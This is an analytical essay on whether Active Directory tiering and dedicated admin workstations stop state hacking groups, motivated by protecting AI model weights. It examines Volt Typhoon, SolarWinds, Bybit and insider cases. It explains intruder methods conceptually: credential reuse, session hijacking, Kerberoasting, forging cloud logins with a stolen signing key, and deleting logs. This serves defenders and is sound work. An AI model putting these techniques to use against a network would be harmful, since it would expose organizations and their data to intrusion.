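# Evidence on whether administrative tiering and dedicated workstations stop state operators

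## What tiering and dedicated workstations do, and what counts as stopping a state operator

Most large organizations manage their computers from a central directory, usually Microsoft's Active Directory, which holds the user accounts and checks their logins. It runs on servers called domain controllers. Whoever administers these servers can read, change or lock nearly every Windows machine in the organization, and so can an intruder who takes over an administrator's account. Specialists call such a takeover domain compromise.

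Administrative tiering divides systems and administrator accounts into levels, so that administrators never use credentials for a higher level on a machine at a lower one. A dedicated workstation is a locked-down computer that an administrator uses only for administration, with no email or general web browsing. Many sources call it a privileged access workstation (PAW) or a secure admin workstation (SAW).

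Security agencies in several countries recommend both administrative tiering and dedicated workstations. It is much less clear how well these measures work against a state operator, meaning a person or team that breaks into networks for a government. They might defeat the operator, only slow the intrusion and make it easier to notice, or mostly hinder ordinary criminals. This matters to companies that train frontier AI models, because they have to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) away from governments that want them.

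### How one login opens the next machine

Windows keeps proof of a login in memory so that a user can open shared folders and mail without typing a password each time. The proof may be the password itself, a hash (a scrambled form of the password that Windows will often accept in its place) or a ticket, which works like a temporary identity card. SensePost's *From flat networks to locked up domains with tiering models* (2026), written by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into networks at their owners' request), explains that an intruder with administrator rights on a machine can take the credentials of whoever is logged in there and reuse them on other systems. Guarding the memory that holds these credentials only partly helps, because the intruder can also take over a session that is already logged in, without ever learning the password, which is called session theft.

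Microsoft publishes a table showing which common methods of remote administration leave reusable credentials on the machine being administered. Logging in at the keyboard does, and so does a Remote Desktop session, in which the administrator sees and controls the distant machine's screen. This is true even if the administrator uses a smart card. An ordinary network login, such as opening a shared folder on a server, normally leaves none. Every method exposes credentials on the administrator's own computer, so Microsoft recommends a dedicated workstation for sensitive accounts.

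Take an organization with no tiering.

1. An employee opens a malicious attachment, and the intruder gains administrator rights on her laptop.
2. She complains that the laptop is slow. A help-desk technician logs in to it by Remote Desktop, and the intruder copies his credentials.
3. The technician's account also administers a file server. The intruder logs in there as the technician.
4. A domain administrator has a session open on the file server, where she is repairing a failed backup. The intruder takes her credentials and logs in to a domain controller.

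Once the intruder controls the laptop, they need no further software flaw, because every later login uses a valid account with valid permissions. *Microsoft Tiering Model*, a guide from cirosec, a firm that does penetration tests, describes the same movement from machine to machine and adds that an organization can rarely trust a domain fully again after an attacker has taken it over.

### The same intrusion with the controls in place

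The usual scheme has three tiers. Tier 0 holds the domain controllers and anything else that can take control of all the other systems. Tier 1 holds the ordinary servers and their business data, and Tier 2 holds the laptops and desktops. Under Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges*, domain administrators cannot log on to servers or workstations, and server administrators cannot log on to workstations. Someone who does both jobs gets an account for each. cirosec counts at least four accounts for an administrator who works in all three tiers, including an ordinary one for mail and the web.

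In the same intrusion under tiering, the employee still opens the attachment, and the intruder still gets the technician's credentials, because technicians have to log in to laptops. Those credentials now give access to other laptops and whatever their users can read, but not to any server. If the intruder reaches the file server anyway, through an unpatched flaw, much of Tier 1 could be compromised too, because server administrators may be logged in there. Domain administrators will not be logged in there. If the organization enforces the rule technically, the domain controller rejects a Tier 0 login from a machine outside the tier, so an administrator cannot break the rule even if she tries.

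The dedicated workstation addresses a different attack, in which the intruder phishes the domain administrator directly. She uses only her ordinary account on her everyday laptop and types her Tier 0 password on the dedicated workstation, which receives no email.

Tiering and dedicated workstations still leave an intruder several options. The intruder still has the laptops and may have servers, which can be enough to steal documents or source code, since the business data sits in Tier 1. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, notes that intruders often gain significant access without the highest privileges, for instance through service accounts. Every laptop must also be able to connect to the domain controllers to log in, so an intruder in Tier 2 can still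 reach a flaw in those login services. The intruder may also attack the management systems that install software or updates on the domain controllers.

Tiering and dedicated workstations act on stolen credentials. MITRE's *Privileged Account Management* (2019), part of a widely used catalogue of attack techniques and countermeasures, recommends keeping privileged accounts within their tiers as a defence against several ways of extracting credentials from Windows. It recommends only that an internet-facing application's own account have few rights as a defence against attacks on a flaw in that application.

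### A system is only as trustworthy as whatever controls it

The tier boundaries follow from one rule, which Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* calls the clean source principle. Everything a system's security depends on must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself, because an intruder who controls something that controls the target also controls the target. cirosec sorts systems by this principle, placing any system that controls another in the same tier or a higher one. An update server that installs software on domain controllers is therefore Tier 0, regardless of who runs it.

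Dependencies also form chains. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) describes a company that keeps its most valuable source code in a private repository on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Employees log in to GitHub through Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, which copies its accounts from the company's own Active Directory. So whoever controls Active Directory can reach the code, although the person who looks after the repository may never have thought about Active Directory. SpecterOps sells software that maps such chains and has an interest in making them look alarming, but the logic of the example does not depend on that.

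A dedicated workstation depends on its operating system, which depends on the installation files and the firm that supplied them, and it is not obvious where this chain ends. Microsoft writes that a rigorous review of each component in the supply chain would suit organizations facing highly sophisticated attackers, but ranks it below its other recommendations. That is sensible for most organizations, though it leaves a gap in the standard version of these controls that a well-funded state could exploit.

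### Full tiering and its partial forms

An organization can have "tiering" in name and leave the original chain nearly intact. Under full tiering, administrators hold separate accounts for each tier, and the domain enforces the boundaries. Everything that can control Tier 0 is in Tier 0. Administrators use Tier 0 accounts only from dedicated workstations, and any machine that relays their sessions serves only that tier. Schemes differ in detail. For example, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has four tiers and requires dedicated workstations only for higher-risk work in the top two.

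The weakest partial form of tiering gives each administrator one extra account, which they use from their normal laptop for everything up to the domain controllers. A cirosec consultant says that testers of such networks often control the domain before lunch. Splitting that account into three adds little protection if the administrator uses all three on the same laptop, because an intruder who controls the laptop can record what the administrator types.

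Many organizations make administrators connect through an intermediate machine called a jump server. *Security architecture anti-patterns*, 2019 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats this as a common misunderstanding when the administrator connects from an ordinary device. A jump server helps defenders watch what administrators do and reduces the number of ways in, but it cannot make an untrustworthy laptop safe, because malicious software on the laptop can wait until the administrator has passed both authentication factors and then take over the session. SensePost's tester reports doing this several times.

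A shared intermediary can weaken tiering. In *When the shield becomes the sword*, UgurTGudekli (2026) describes an intrusion, investigated by Microsoft's incident responders, in which the intruder went from a help-desk workstation to full domain compromise in under four hours. The intruder went through the organization's privileged access management server, which stores administrators' passwords and relays their sessions. In the pattern he describes, such a server sits in Tier 1 but handles Tier 0 logins, so anyone who administers Tier 1 can obtain the credentials that control the domain. He does not say whether the intruder was a criminal or a state operator. The case shows how quickly an intruder can cross a tier boundary through a misplaced server, but not how the same intruder would have fared against a boundary without that weakness. Microsoft's *Privileged access* reports, based on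 incidents the company has investigated, that using these products does not compensate for an intruder's control of the administrator's own device.

Dedicated workstations also vary in how fully they separate administrative work from everyday work. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) rates two physical machines as the most secure arrangement but accepts that a hardened virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, may be sufficient. In separate guidance on secure administration, the directorate advises against running the administrative environment as a virtual machine on the everyday laptop, because an intruder on the laptop can record what the administrator types. Running mail and web browsing in a virtual machine on the administrative computer is considerably safer.

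Even full tiering weakens over time. According to SpecterOps, customers who had introduced it with Microsoft's help later mapped their networks and found many routes to the top tier still open. SpecterOps says that small permission changes, made one at a time, had eroded tiers that took more than a year to build. It gives no numbers, but such erosion is to be expected when tiering depends on thousands of settings staying unchanged.

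### Four results behind the word "stop"

Stopping a state operator most plainly means that the operator fails. The Australian agency and its partners write that a tiered model makes many techniques against Active Directory significantly harder and some impossible. The example supports this in one respect, because nobody can steal a domain administrator's credentials from a file server that she never logs in to. But blocking a technique does not by itself defeat the operator, who fails only when every route he can find and is willing to spend resources on is closed.

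The controls may instead delay the operator. The Australian guidance on secure administration claims that its controls prevent intruders from reaching privileged accounts or "greatly" delay them. A delay of weeks may save the organization if an alert fires or someone installs the missing patch in the meantime. If nobody is watching, the operator still steals the documents, even if it takes him three months instead of three days.

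Stopping an intruder can mean detecting and removing him. The agencies argue that once the easy techniques are gone, intruders have to use more complex and riskier ones, which defenders are more likely to notice. Tiering also makes abnormal behaviour easier to define. Where all administration runs through a jump server, a Remote Desktop connection from an ordinary laptop to a critical server has no innocent explanation, whereas in a network without such rules it looks like routine work. These arguments come from a guidance document and rest on reasoning about how the techniques work. They also depend on a defender reading the logs.

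Defenders who detect an intruder still have to remove them. The same agencies warn that sophisticated intruders can persist inside Active Directory for months or even years, and that evicting the most determined may require rebuilding the directory. Tiering and dedicated workstations help with removal if they are already in place, because responders otherwise spend the first part of an incident building a safe environment to work from.

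The operator may also reach his goal without going near a domain controller, by copying files from a Tier 1 server or taking over an employee's session with a cloud service. Someone who judges tiering by whether the operator took over the domain would count this as a success, even though the organization has lost what it was trying to protect.

The public record does not cover these results equally, because investigators write about discovered intrusions. They have little to report when an operator gave up and nothing when an operator is still inside undetected. Published cases therefore provide more evidence about detection and late discovery than about operators failing.

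### State operators and commodity attackers

The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) distinguishes commodity tools from bespoke ones and, separately, untargeted attacks from targeted ones. A commodity attack usually means using widely available tools against whichever victim is easiest, generally for money. State operators or their governments choose specific victims, but the operators may well use the same tools. Both kinds of intruder want control of the domain, as the Australian agency and its partners point out, and both may begin with a phished laptop. They differ in how they respond when the easy route is closed.

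The designers of these controls count on the fact that a criminal looking for any victim who will pay can move on to another organization. cirosec aims to raise the attacker's effort out of proportion to the defender's, so that in the best case the attacker finds an easier victim, and Microsoft's strategy similarly includes spoiling the attacker's return on investment. A state operator with orders to get one particular company's data can't switch to an easier victim. He can spend longer, pay for an unknown software flaw, or come in through a supplier. Time and money still matter to him, though, because his team has other assignments and an expensive tool loses value once a defender has seen it at work.

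Budgets also vary enormously among states and among operations by the same state. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out five security levels for model weights and covers attackers from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations. Its highest category is a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable institutions, with the equivalent of about 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. No government can run many of those. Most state operations are less than the state's best effort, and their operators have good reason to try phishing a laptop user or stealing a technician's password before anything expensive. A tiered network might stop a team that has a deadline and other targets, but still fall to the same government if breaching that network became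 its top priority.

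## The case that these controls stop or expose state operators

The strongest version of the case for tiering and dedicated workstations is that state operators usually rely on stolen credentials and ordinary administration tools, so an organization that blocks those methods will defeat most of their operations. A weaker version is only that the controls force an intruder to take more steps and make misuse of an administrator's account easier to notice.

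Schneier (2016) states the premise of this case in *Credential Stealing as an Attack Vector*. He argues that intruders of every kind, including foreign governments, most often break in by stealing and using a valid credential, which spares them the search for a software flaw and lowers the risk of discovery. His examples include the Chinese breach of the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015 and the theft of files from the cyber-arms maker Hacking Team. The Hacking Team example is less clear-cut, because a reader pointed out beneath the essay that the intruder, by his own account, had first spent two weeks developing an attack on an unknown flaw in an embedded device. Intrusions often combine the two methods, using a flaw to get in and then credentials to reach other systems. Tiering and dedicated workstations act mainly on the use of credentials.

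### Rob Joyce's account from the attacking side

Schneier relies mainly on Rob Joyce, who at the time led Tailored Access Operations, the US National Security Agency (NSA) unit that breaks into foreign networks. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, a talk at the USENIX Enigma conference, Joyce (2016) told defenders how to hinder intruders like his own staff. He divided an intrusion into six stages: reconnaissance, the first break-in, securing a lasting foothold, installing tools, moving through the network, and collecting the data.

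Tiering matters most at the fifth stage, because an intruder rarely starts on the machine he wants. Joyce said that nothing frustrated his team more than being inside a network, knowing where the target was and having no path to it (Ferran, 2016, *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit*). ExtraHop's *Dissecting the NSA's Six-Phase Playbook for Hacking Networks* quotes his remedies, which include limiting administrators' privileges, dividing up access and requiring two-factor authentication.

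Schneier quotes Joyce on how seldom states need a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Joyce said there were "so many more vectors that are easier, less risky, and more productive", and those include phishing emails and known but unpatched flaws. Schneier takes him to mean that credential theft is how the NSA gets into networks, but the quote is not specifically about credential theft.

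Other accounts of the talk come closer to Schneier's reading. Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System*, a repost of Wired's report, describes administrators' credentials as the main target. Markman, in *Fast-Forward*, a column for university technologists, notes that Joyce stressed passwords left in scripts and the reuse of stolen password hashes. Tiering is meant to stop intruders from using stolen hashes to reach the domain controllers. But press accounts of the talk mention neither tiering nor dedicated workstations, so Joyce's talk is better evidence for the principle behind these controls than for the controls themselves.

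Joyce said that "well-run networks really do make our job hard," but he did not claim that good practice would keep his unit out. He said that persistence and focus would get an intruder into any large network. If 97 parts of a network pass a test and three obscure ones fail, a state operator will attack the three. The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) adds that NSA testers had returned to some networks after two years and found the faults they had reported still there. An operator seldom needs anything better than a stolen password against networks like those. We can therefore learn a good deal from Joyce's experience about typical networks, but much less about fully tiered ones.

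Some listeners doubted Joyce's motives. eWeek's *NSA Gives Advice on Defending Against Nation State Attackers* quotes Schneier's view that the NSA thinks its methods are too sophisticated for this advice to slow it much. Joyce had been deputy head of the NSA's defensive directorate and probably did want American networks to be safer. He could have given honest advice without revealing the methods that defeat it.

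### How Volt Typhoon used stolen credentials

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a detailed account of intrusions by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group. It draws on the agencies' own work at the victim organizations, which are mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The agencies believe the group is preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, rather than gathering intelligence in the usual way.

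The group's behavior after getting in closely fits the strong claim. Its operators rarely use malware. They type commands by hand, use tools already present on the victim's machines and log in with valid accounts. Typically they obtain an administrator's credentials, connect to a domain controller by Remote Desktop and copy the Active Directory database, which holds a hash of every account's password. They probably then crack the hashes on their own computers, which gives them many more working passwords.

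The agencies found signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. It did so partly by repeatedly stealing credentials. At one victim it probably copied the database from three domain controllers over four years, and at another it took the database twice in nine months.

The group usually gets in by exploiting a flaw in a firewall, router or remote-access device, and often exploits a second flaw to obtain an administrator's credentials. Tiering and dedicated workstations do not fix the first flaw, so they could only have stopped the group after it got in.

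The advisory does not say whether any victim had tiering. Some were small organizations with limited security, and several details suggest weak separation of administrative access. One victim had left a domain administrator's account on an internet-facing firewall, where the intruders apparently found it. Tiering forbids this, and a domain that enforced its tiers would have refused logons with that account from outside Tier 0. At another victim, the operators went to a network administrator's workstation for the browser history. Four months later they came back for the browser's saved passwords and the key that decrypts them. If the administrator had done all administrative work on a dedicated workstation, that browser would probably have held little of use to them.

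An intrusion at a water-sector organization is a harder test for the controls. The operators connected with an administrator's credentials and over nine months reached four systems:

- a file server, from which they copied files;
- a domain controller;
- an Oracle management server;
- a vCenter server, which manages virtual machines and in this case held saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

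Enforced tiers should have kept a server administrator's account off the domain controller. But the file server is an ordinary Tier 1 system, and many organizations would put the vCenter server in Tier 1 too. With one stolen Tier 1 account, the operators might have taken the files and got within reach of the water equipment without controlling the domain. An organization that applied the clean source principle strictly would have given the vCenter server the same protection as the most important machine it controls.

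Full tiering would probably have blocked the group's usual method at the step where it takes over the domain. That would have been a serious setback for the operators, who kept getting fresh passwords from the domain controllers. But they might not have given up. The agencies report that the group studies each victim beforehand, adapts its methods to what it finds and is skilled at finding unknown flaws. The agencies don't describe any intrusion that tiering stopped.

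### What governments advise, and on what grounds

The Volt Typhoon advisory recommends that organizations separate administrators' accounts into tiers, so that one compromised account does less damage, and allow administrative work only from workstations hardened to suit the tier. Neither control is among the three actions it lists for immediate attention, which are patching internet-facing systems, adopting phishing-resistant authentication and turning on central logging. Those priorities make sense against a group that enters through unpatched devices. The advisory refers readers to Microsoft's older model for tiering, and its version history lists only the original edition.

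CISA (2024) announced the allied guide to protecting Active Directory that September. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Microsoft's newer Enterprise Access Model, which replaces the older tiers and also covers networks that connect Active Directory to cloud services. The guide addresses 17 techniques that the agencies have seen intruders use. They reason that tiering makes many of these techniques harder and forces intruders into riskier ones, but they cite no comparison between organizations with tiering and those without.

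Reasoning is enough to show that tiering blocks some credential theft, but it is less convincing as support for the general claim that tiering makes intruders easier to detect. Kerberoasting, one of the 17 techniques, lets any user request a ticket encrypted with a service account's password hash and then guess the password offline. Tiering does not prevent the request. The guide's remedies are long passwords, fewer such accounts and keeping those accounts out of the most powerful groups. According to the guide, the request also looks like ordinary activity and is hard to detect. An intruder blocked by tiering may therefore switch to another technique that is just as hard to detect.

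MITRE's catalogue also bases its advice on how the attacks work. Its entry on privileged accounts, revised in December 2024, adds that only dedicated workstations should be able to administer federation servers, which confirm users' identities to cloud services. An intruder who controls such a server may be able to forge logins, so its administrators need the same protection as those who run domain controllers.

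Dedicated workstations are also useful once an intruder is inside the network, because responders who change administrators' passwords from a compromised laptop may expose the new ones to him. CISA's *Configure Tactical Privileged Access Workstation* (2025), an entry in its playbook for evicting intruders, explains how to set up a clean machine during an incident. Responders use dedicated hardware, block its internet access and all remote access to it, and let domain administrators log in only from that machine. They also place a jump server between the workstation and the compromised network, and avoid reusing any peripheral that has been connected to that network.

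CISA cautions that the workstation will not protect against an adversary who already has privileged access. It keeps the responders' credentials from being exposed again, but they still have to revoke the intruder's existing access. The agencies tell Volt Typhoon's victims to assume the whole domain is compromised and to reset every user's password. CISA also warns that a hastily built workstation may break software the responders need. The entry is still at version 1.0, from March 2025. It cites Microsoft's guidance, a US military configuration standard and a vendor's blog post, but no results from past evictions.

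Salt Typhoon, a set of Chinese intrusions into telecommunications companies, exposes a gap in tiering that covers only Windows. CISA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* describes activity that partly overlaps with these intrusions, in which the operators focus on routers, including the large ones that carry a provider's main traffic. They often alter the routers to keep long-term access, and use compromised devices and trusted connections to move into other networks.

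An intruder who controls a router may be able to observe or redirect traffic without a Windows password, so strict tiers in Active Directory would do little to stop this. A telecommunications company therefore has to apply the same separation to its network equipment. MITRE advises administrators not to share credentials between network devices and other systems, so that a password stolen from one does not give access to the other. Under the clean source principle, the computers engineers use to manage routers need as much protection as the routers.

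### More steps, and more chances to notice

The weaker claim, that these controls expose an operator, can hold even if he reaches his target. If tiering closes the short route to the domain controllers, he has to take a longer one, and each step gives the defenders another chance to notice him.

Suppose the defenders notice each of n steps with probability p, independently of the others. They miss any one step with probability 1 − p and all n steps with probability (1 − p)^n, so they notice at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

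| Chance of noticing each step | Over 4 steps | Over 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 5% | 19% | 46% |
| 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 20% | 59% | 93% |

If an intruder has a 5% chance of being detected at each step, going from four steps to twelve raises the overall chance of detection from about 19% to 46%. These numbers are illustrative, since none of the government documents counts the steps that tiering adds. Defenders value a longer path because it gives them more chances to detect an intruder, even when no single alarm is reliable.

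The extra steps achieve nothing if nobody is watching. Copying the Active Directory database can leave entries in Windows logs, and the Volt Typhoon advisory lists the ones to look for. Volt Typhoon nevertheless seems to have copied the database from three of one victim's domain controllers over four years. Defenders can't see some other steps at all, such as cracking passwords on the intruder's own computers.

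Tiering can also raise p, and this may matter more than the number of steps. Volt Typhoon's operators logged in to domain controllers with valid administrators' accounts. If administrators may use such accounts only from a few dedicated workstations, defenders can set an alert for logins from anywhere else. Suppose this raises the chance of detecting that login to 80%, while the other three steps in a four-step intrusion stay at 5% each. The overall chance of detection is then about 83%, far higher than for twelve steps at 5% each. This benefit depends on the operator having to make that login and on someone responding to the alert.

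The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, but real ones seldom are, because the same weakness often hides them all. Suppose half of all organizations read their logs and notice each step with a probability of 10%, while the other half notice nothing. The average is still 5%, but the chance of detection over twelve steps is 36% instead of 46%. However many steps tiering adds, the chance of detection in this example can never exceed 50%, because half the organizations don't read their logs.

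A careful operator deliberately makes the steps of an intrusion depend on one another, using what he learns early to make later steps harder to detect. Volt Typhoon's operators extracted records of successful logins, which could show them how each user normally behaved. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. They also deleted selected logs, so a step that defenders missed at the time could become impossible to find later. The eighth or ninth step may therefore carry much less risk than the first.

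Defenders can undo some of this by keeping their records where the intruder cannot alter them. The Volt Typhoon advisory recommends a central log store with restricted access. Joyce described a similar arrangement as a nightmare for his own unit, with a separate device recording network activity and an administrator who actually reads the logs. Even then, the alert has to come in time. The formula counts an intrusion as detected even if the defenders notice only the last step, when the files may already have been taken.

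## The case that capable state operators go around them

Someone can accept that tiering and dedicated workstations block the theft of administrators' credentials and still doubt that they stop a capable state operator. The argument has four premises:

1. A determined operator needs only one working route to his target.
2. Tiering and dedicated workstations close only the routes that run through exposed administrator credentials.
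3. Other routes exist.
4. A state can afford them.

If all four hold, the controls change how the operator gets in, but not whether he does.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, argued in 2026 that state operators work within what an organization already trusts, using valid credentials and the organization's own tools. Most organizations rarely question their vendors' software, their vetted staff or their certified cloud providers, and Talos thinks state operators have built their methods around that. They also have the resources to use an unknown flaw or a supply-chain compromise against a single target. Google Cloud Security's *Strategy Guide* (2026), which introduces advice from Mandiant's incident responders, adds that skilled groups have shown there is no formal security boundary between an organization's own network and its cloud services. Joyce had earlier made much the same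 point from an attacker's perspective.

Tiering can be well worth the money and effort even if some states can get around it, and Talos still recommends it. For teams with little money, Talos puts tiering alongside multi-factor authentication for administrators and a review of service accounts. It judges that these typically reduce more risk per hour of work than any project on individual devices, but gives no figures.

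### The cheapest route sets the price

Suppose an operator has n routes to his target, and let cᵢ measure the money, staff time and risk of exposing a valuable tool that route i involves. He will choose the route with the smallest value, min(c₁, …, cₙ), and he goes ahead only if that value is no more than B, the most he is able and willing to commit to this target. The table uses arbitrary units.

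| Stolen administrator credentials | Hijacked developer session | Poisoned software update | Operator's cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose tiering raises the effort needed to steal an administrator's credentials from 1 to 20. If hijacking a developer's session takes 5, the operator will do that instead, so the least effort he needs rises only from 1 to 5. Making the credentials harder still to steal, at 100, would leave that minimum at 5. The defender would do better to spend the money on protecting developers' sessions, which would raise the minimum to 8.

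Whether tiering stops this operator depends on his budget, B. With a budget of 3, he could have taken the original route, but the others all exceed his budget, so tiering stops him. With a budget of 6, he hijacks the session instead. People who agree about what tiering does to stolen credentials can therefore still disagree about whether it stops states, because they differ on how much the next route requires or how large the budget is.

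The example understates the operator's difficulty because it assumes he knows how hard each route is. He has to find that out, and he may spend months on a supplier whose software turns out to have no useful access. He needs only one route, but every step along it has to work, and if he wants to stay hidden, he can fail by being noticed at any step.

### Poisoned updates and forged logins: SolarWinds

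SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software monitors and manages other organizations' networks. In 2020 intruders inserted a malicious component into Orion before its release. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) explains that the component carried SolarWinds' genuine signature, so customers had no obvious reason to distrust it. Once installed, the component contacted a domain that the intruders controlled, and they chose which victims to pursue. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

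The intruders did not need to touch an administrator's machine to get in through Orion. Orion was also a very useful entry point because it usually holds many highly privileged accounts.

At some victims, the operators went on to the cloud. An organization that uses Microsoft's cloud services can keep the login check on its own network, where a federation server running Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) confirms who the user is. The server then issues a token, a short message naming the user, and signs it with a private key. The cloud service trusts any token with a valid signature, so anyone who copies the key can write a token for any user, including the most powerful administrator, without that user's password or second factor. The cloud's security therefore depends on the machines that sign the tokens. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) stresses that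 such forgery does not reflect a flaw in the design of these systems.

Forged tokens also weaken one of the better arguments for tiering, that it makes misuse of administrators' accounts stand out. An alert on domain controller logins from unexpected machines will not fire if the intruder logs in directly to the cloud. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* (2021) recommends looking for cloud logins with no matching login on the organisation's own federation server. But this check requires both sets of logs, and standard Microsoft licences at the time included only 90 days of cloud logs.

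The SolarWinds intrusions only partly fit the "go around" argument. The poisoned update let the intruders in without administrators' credentials, but to get the signing key they first had to move from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's, according to the same CISA alert.

### Would Tier 0 protection for the signing server have helped?

During the investigation, Microsoft advised organizations to treat AD FS servers as Tier 0, restrict who can administer them and put a Tier 0 jump server in front of them. *The 'Ghost' in the Database* (Mathew, 2026) gives similar advice on behalf of Mandiant and also recommends dedicated workstations. It describes an authorized test in which Mandiant's red team copied the active key from an AD FS server and used it to enter the client's Microsoft cloud as a top-level administrator. Mathew argues that defenders must assume the key is stolen once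 an intruder fully controls the server.

How much moving AD FS to Tier 0 would have helped in 2020 depends on what Orion could control at each victim. If Orion held accounts only for ordinary servers, the move would have helped a good deal. The intruders could well have used those accounts to get into AD FS if it ran as a Tier 1 server, but they would have had to find another way in if it was in Tier 0.

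If Orion had held administrative rights over the AD FS server, classifying AD FS as Tier 0 would have achieved nothing until the organization either removed those rights or, following the clean source principle, moved Orion into Tier 0 as well. But moving Orion would have brought the malicious update into Tier 0, and a dedicated workstation would not have stopped it. The organization would have needed to cut Orion off from the internet so that the malicious component could not contact the attackers. CISA told organizations rebuilding Orion to do roughly this, by blocking all its traffic beyond the network segment used for managing devices.

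CISA does not say in its public advisories which arrangement the victims had. Its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told the worst-affected agencies to assume the intruders had the most powerful credentials on the Orion server unless the agencies could show that their credential activity was benign. Tiering determines which credentials those are. It would not have kept the SVR out of the Orion server, but it could have determined whether the SVR could get from there to every mailbox in the organization.

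To include this in the example, suppose the poisoned update's 8 units consist of 7 for the update and 1 for stealing an administrator's credentials once inside. Tiering that raises the credential theft to 20 then raises the whole route to 27. The argument's second premise is therefore too strong as stated, because tiering can also make routes that begin elsewhere harder.

Mathew also recommends keeping the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens without releasing the key. An intruder could probably still get tokens signed while controlling the server, but could not take the key to use later.

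Even a perfectly protected key would have left other routes into the cloud. SC Media reports that forging tokens was only one of four techniques Mandiant described. An organization also cannot put its cloud provider's keys in its own Tier 0, which mattered in 2023 when a Chinese group, Storm-0558, forged logins with a stolen Microsoft key.

### A developer's stolen session: Safe and Bybit

Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, used Safe's wallet software, which required several employees to approve each transfer. On 21 February 2025, they approved what looked like a routine transfer, and the exchange lost about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025).

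The intruders had started with Safe, where a developer downloaded a malicious software project on 4 February, probably after being tricked into it. The intruders took control of the developer's Mac, and by the next day they were inside Safe's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider that hosted its wallet's web page. Safe required a second authentication factor every 12 hours. According to CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, the intruders tried and failed to register their own second-factor device, so they took over sessions the developer had already opened. They kept to the developer's working hours.

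Elastic's *Bit ByBit* reports that by 19 February, the Safe page Bybit used to approve transactions contained code that altered transfers from Bybit's wallet. The code was gone after the theft. Later analysis found no direct compromise of Bybit's own systems, so better tiering inside Bybit would have made no difference. An employee approving the transfer from a dedicated workstation would have loaded the same altered page. Bybit needed a way to check the transaction without relying on Safe's page.

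*Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes a statement in which Safe called the developer "one of the very few personnel that had higher access". The developer's laptop was therefore in effect an administrator's machine, whether or not Safe thought of it as one. If the developer had managed AWS only from a separate dedicated workstation, there would have been no AWS session on the laptop for the malicious project to steal.

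CryptoSlate reports that Safe's security program gave only a few developers privileged access to infrastructure, kept source code apart from infrastructure management, and required several peer reviews for changes to the live product. It is still unclear how the intruders got past the reviews. Elastic suggests they may have overwritten a file in the storage that served the page, without submitting anything for review. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) relayed a forensic finding of no vulnerability in the wallet's source code, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

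The evidence has other gaps. The intruders deleted their malware and the laptop's command history, and Safe described its March report as preliminary. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that a Safe executive declined to say whether the laptop was a work or private device. Elastic notes that the developer's exact permissions are unknown.

This case is better evidence for defining "administrator" more broadly than for the common account of a sophisticated state going around strong security. The operators got around second-factor checks and peer review but, as far as anyone has reported, did not have to get around a dedicated workstation. Defenders should worry more about how little effort the route seems to have taken. The operators got from the laptop to the money in 17 days, and The Hacker News reports signs that they used Kali Linux and Mythic, which anyone can download. In terms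 of the cost example, an organization that protects only its domain administrators may raise the operator's minimum from 1 to 2, not to 5.

### Insiders

An insider doesn't have to break in. Tiering limits an ordinary employee to the access her job requires, but that access may include the documents a foreign government wants. If the insider is an administrator, the organization has already given him a dedicated workstation.

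North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at American companies, with help from accomplices in the United States. Six accomplices in one US Justice Department case received at least $696,000 in total. The workers also gained access to employers' data and source code. Between January and April 2024, someone overseas accessed a laptop and files at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen data included export-controlled military information.

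Much of the money the companies paid went abroad, so the scheme's main purpose may have been to earn it. The case is therefore good evidence that a state can get its people hired, but weaker evidence that it can place them where it likes. A planted worker's salary may also cover the cost of planting them.

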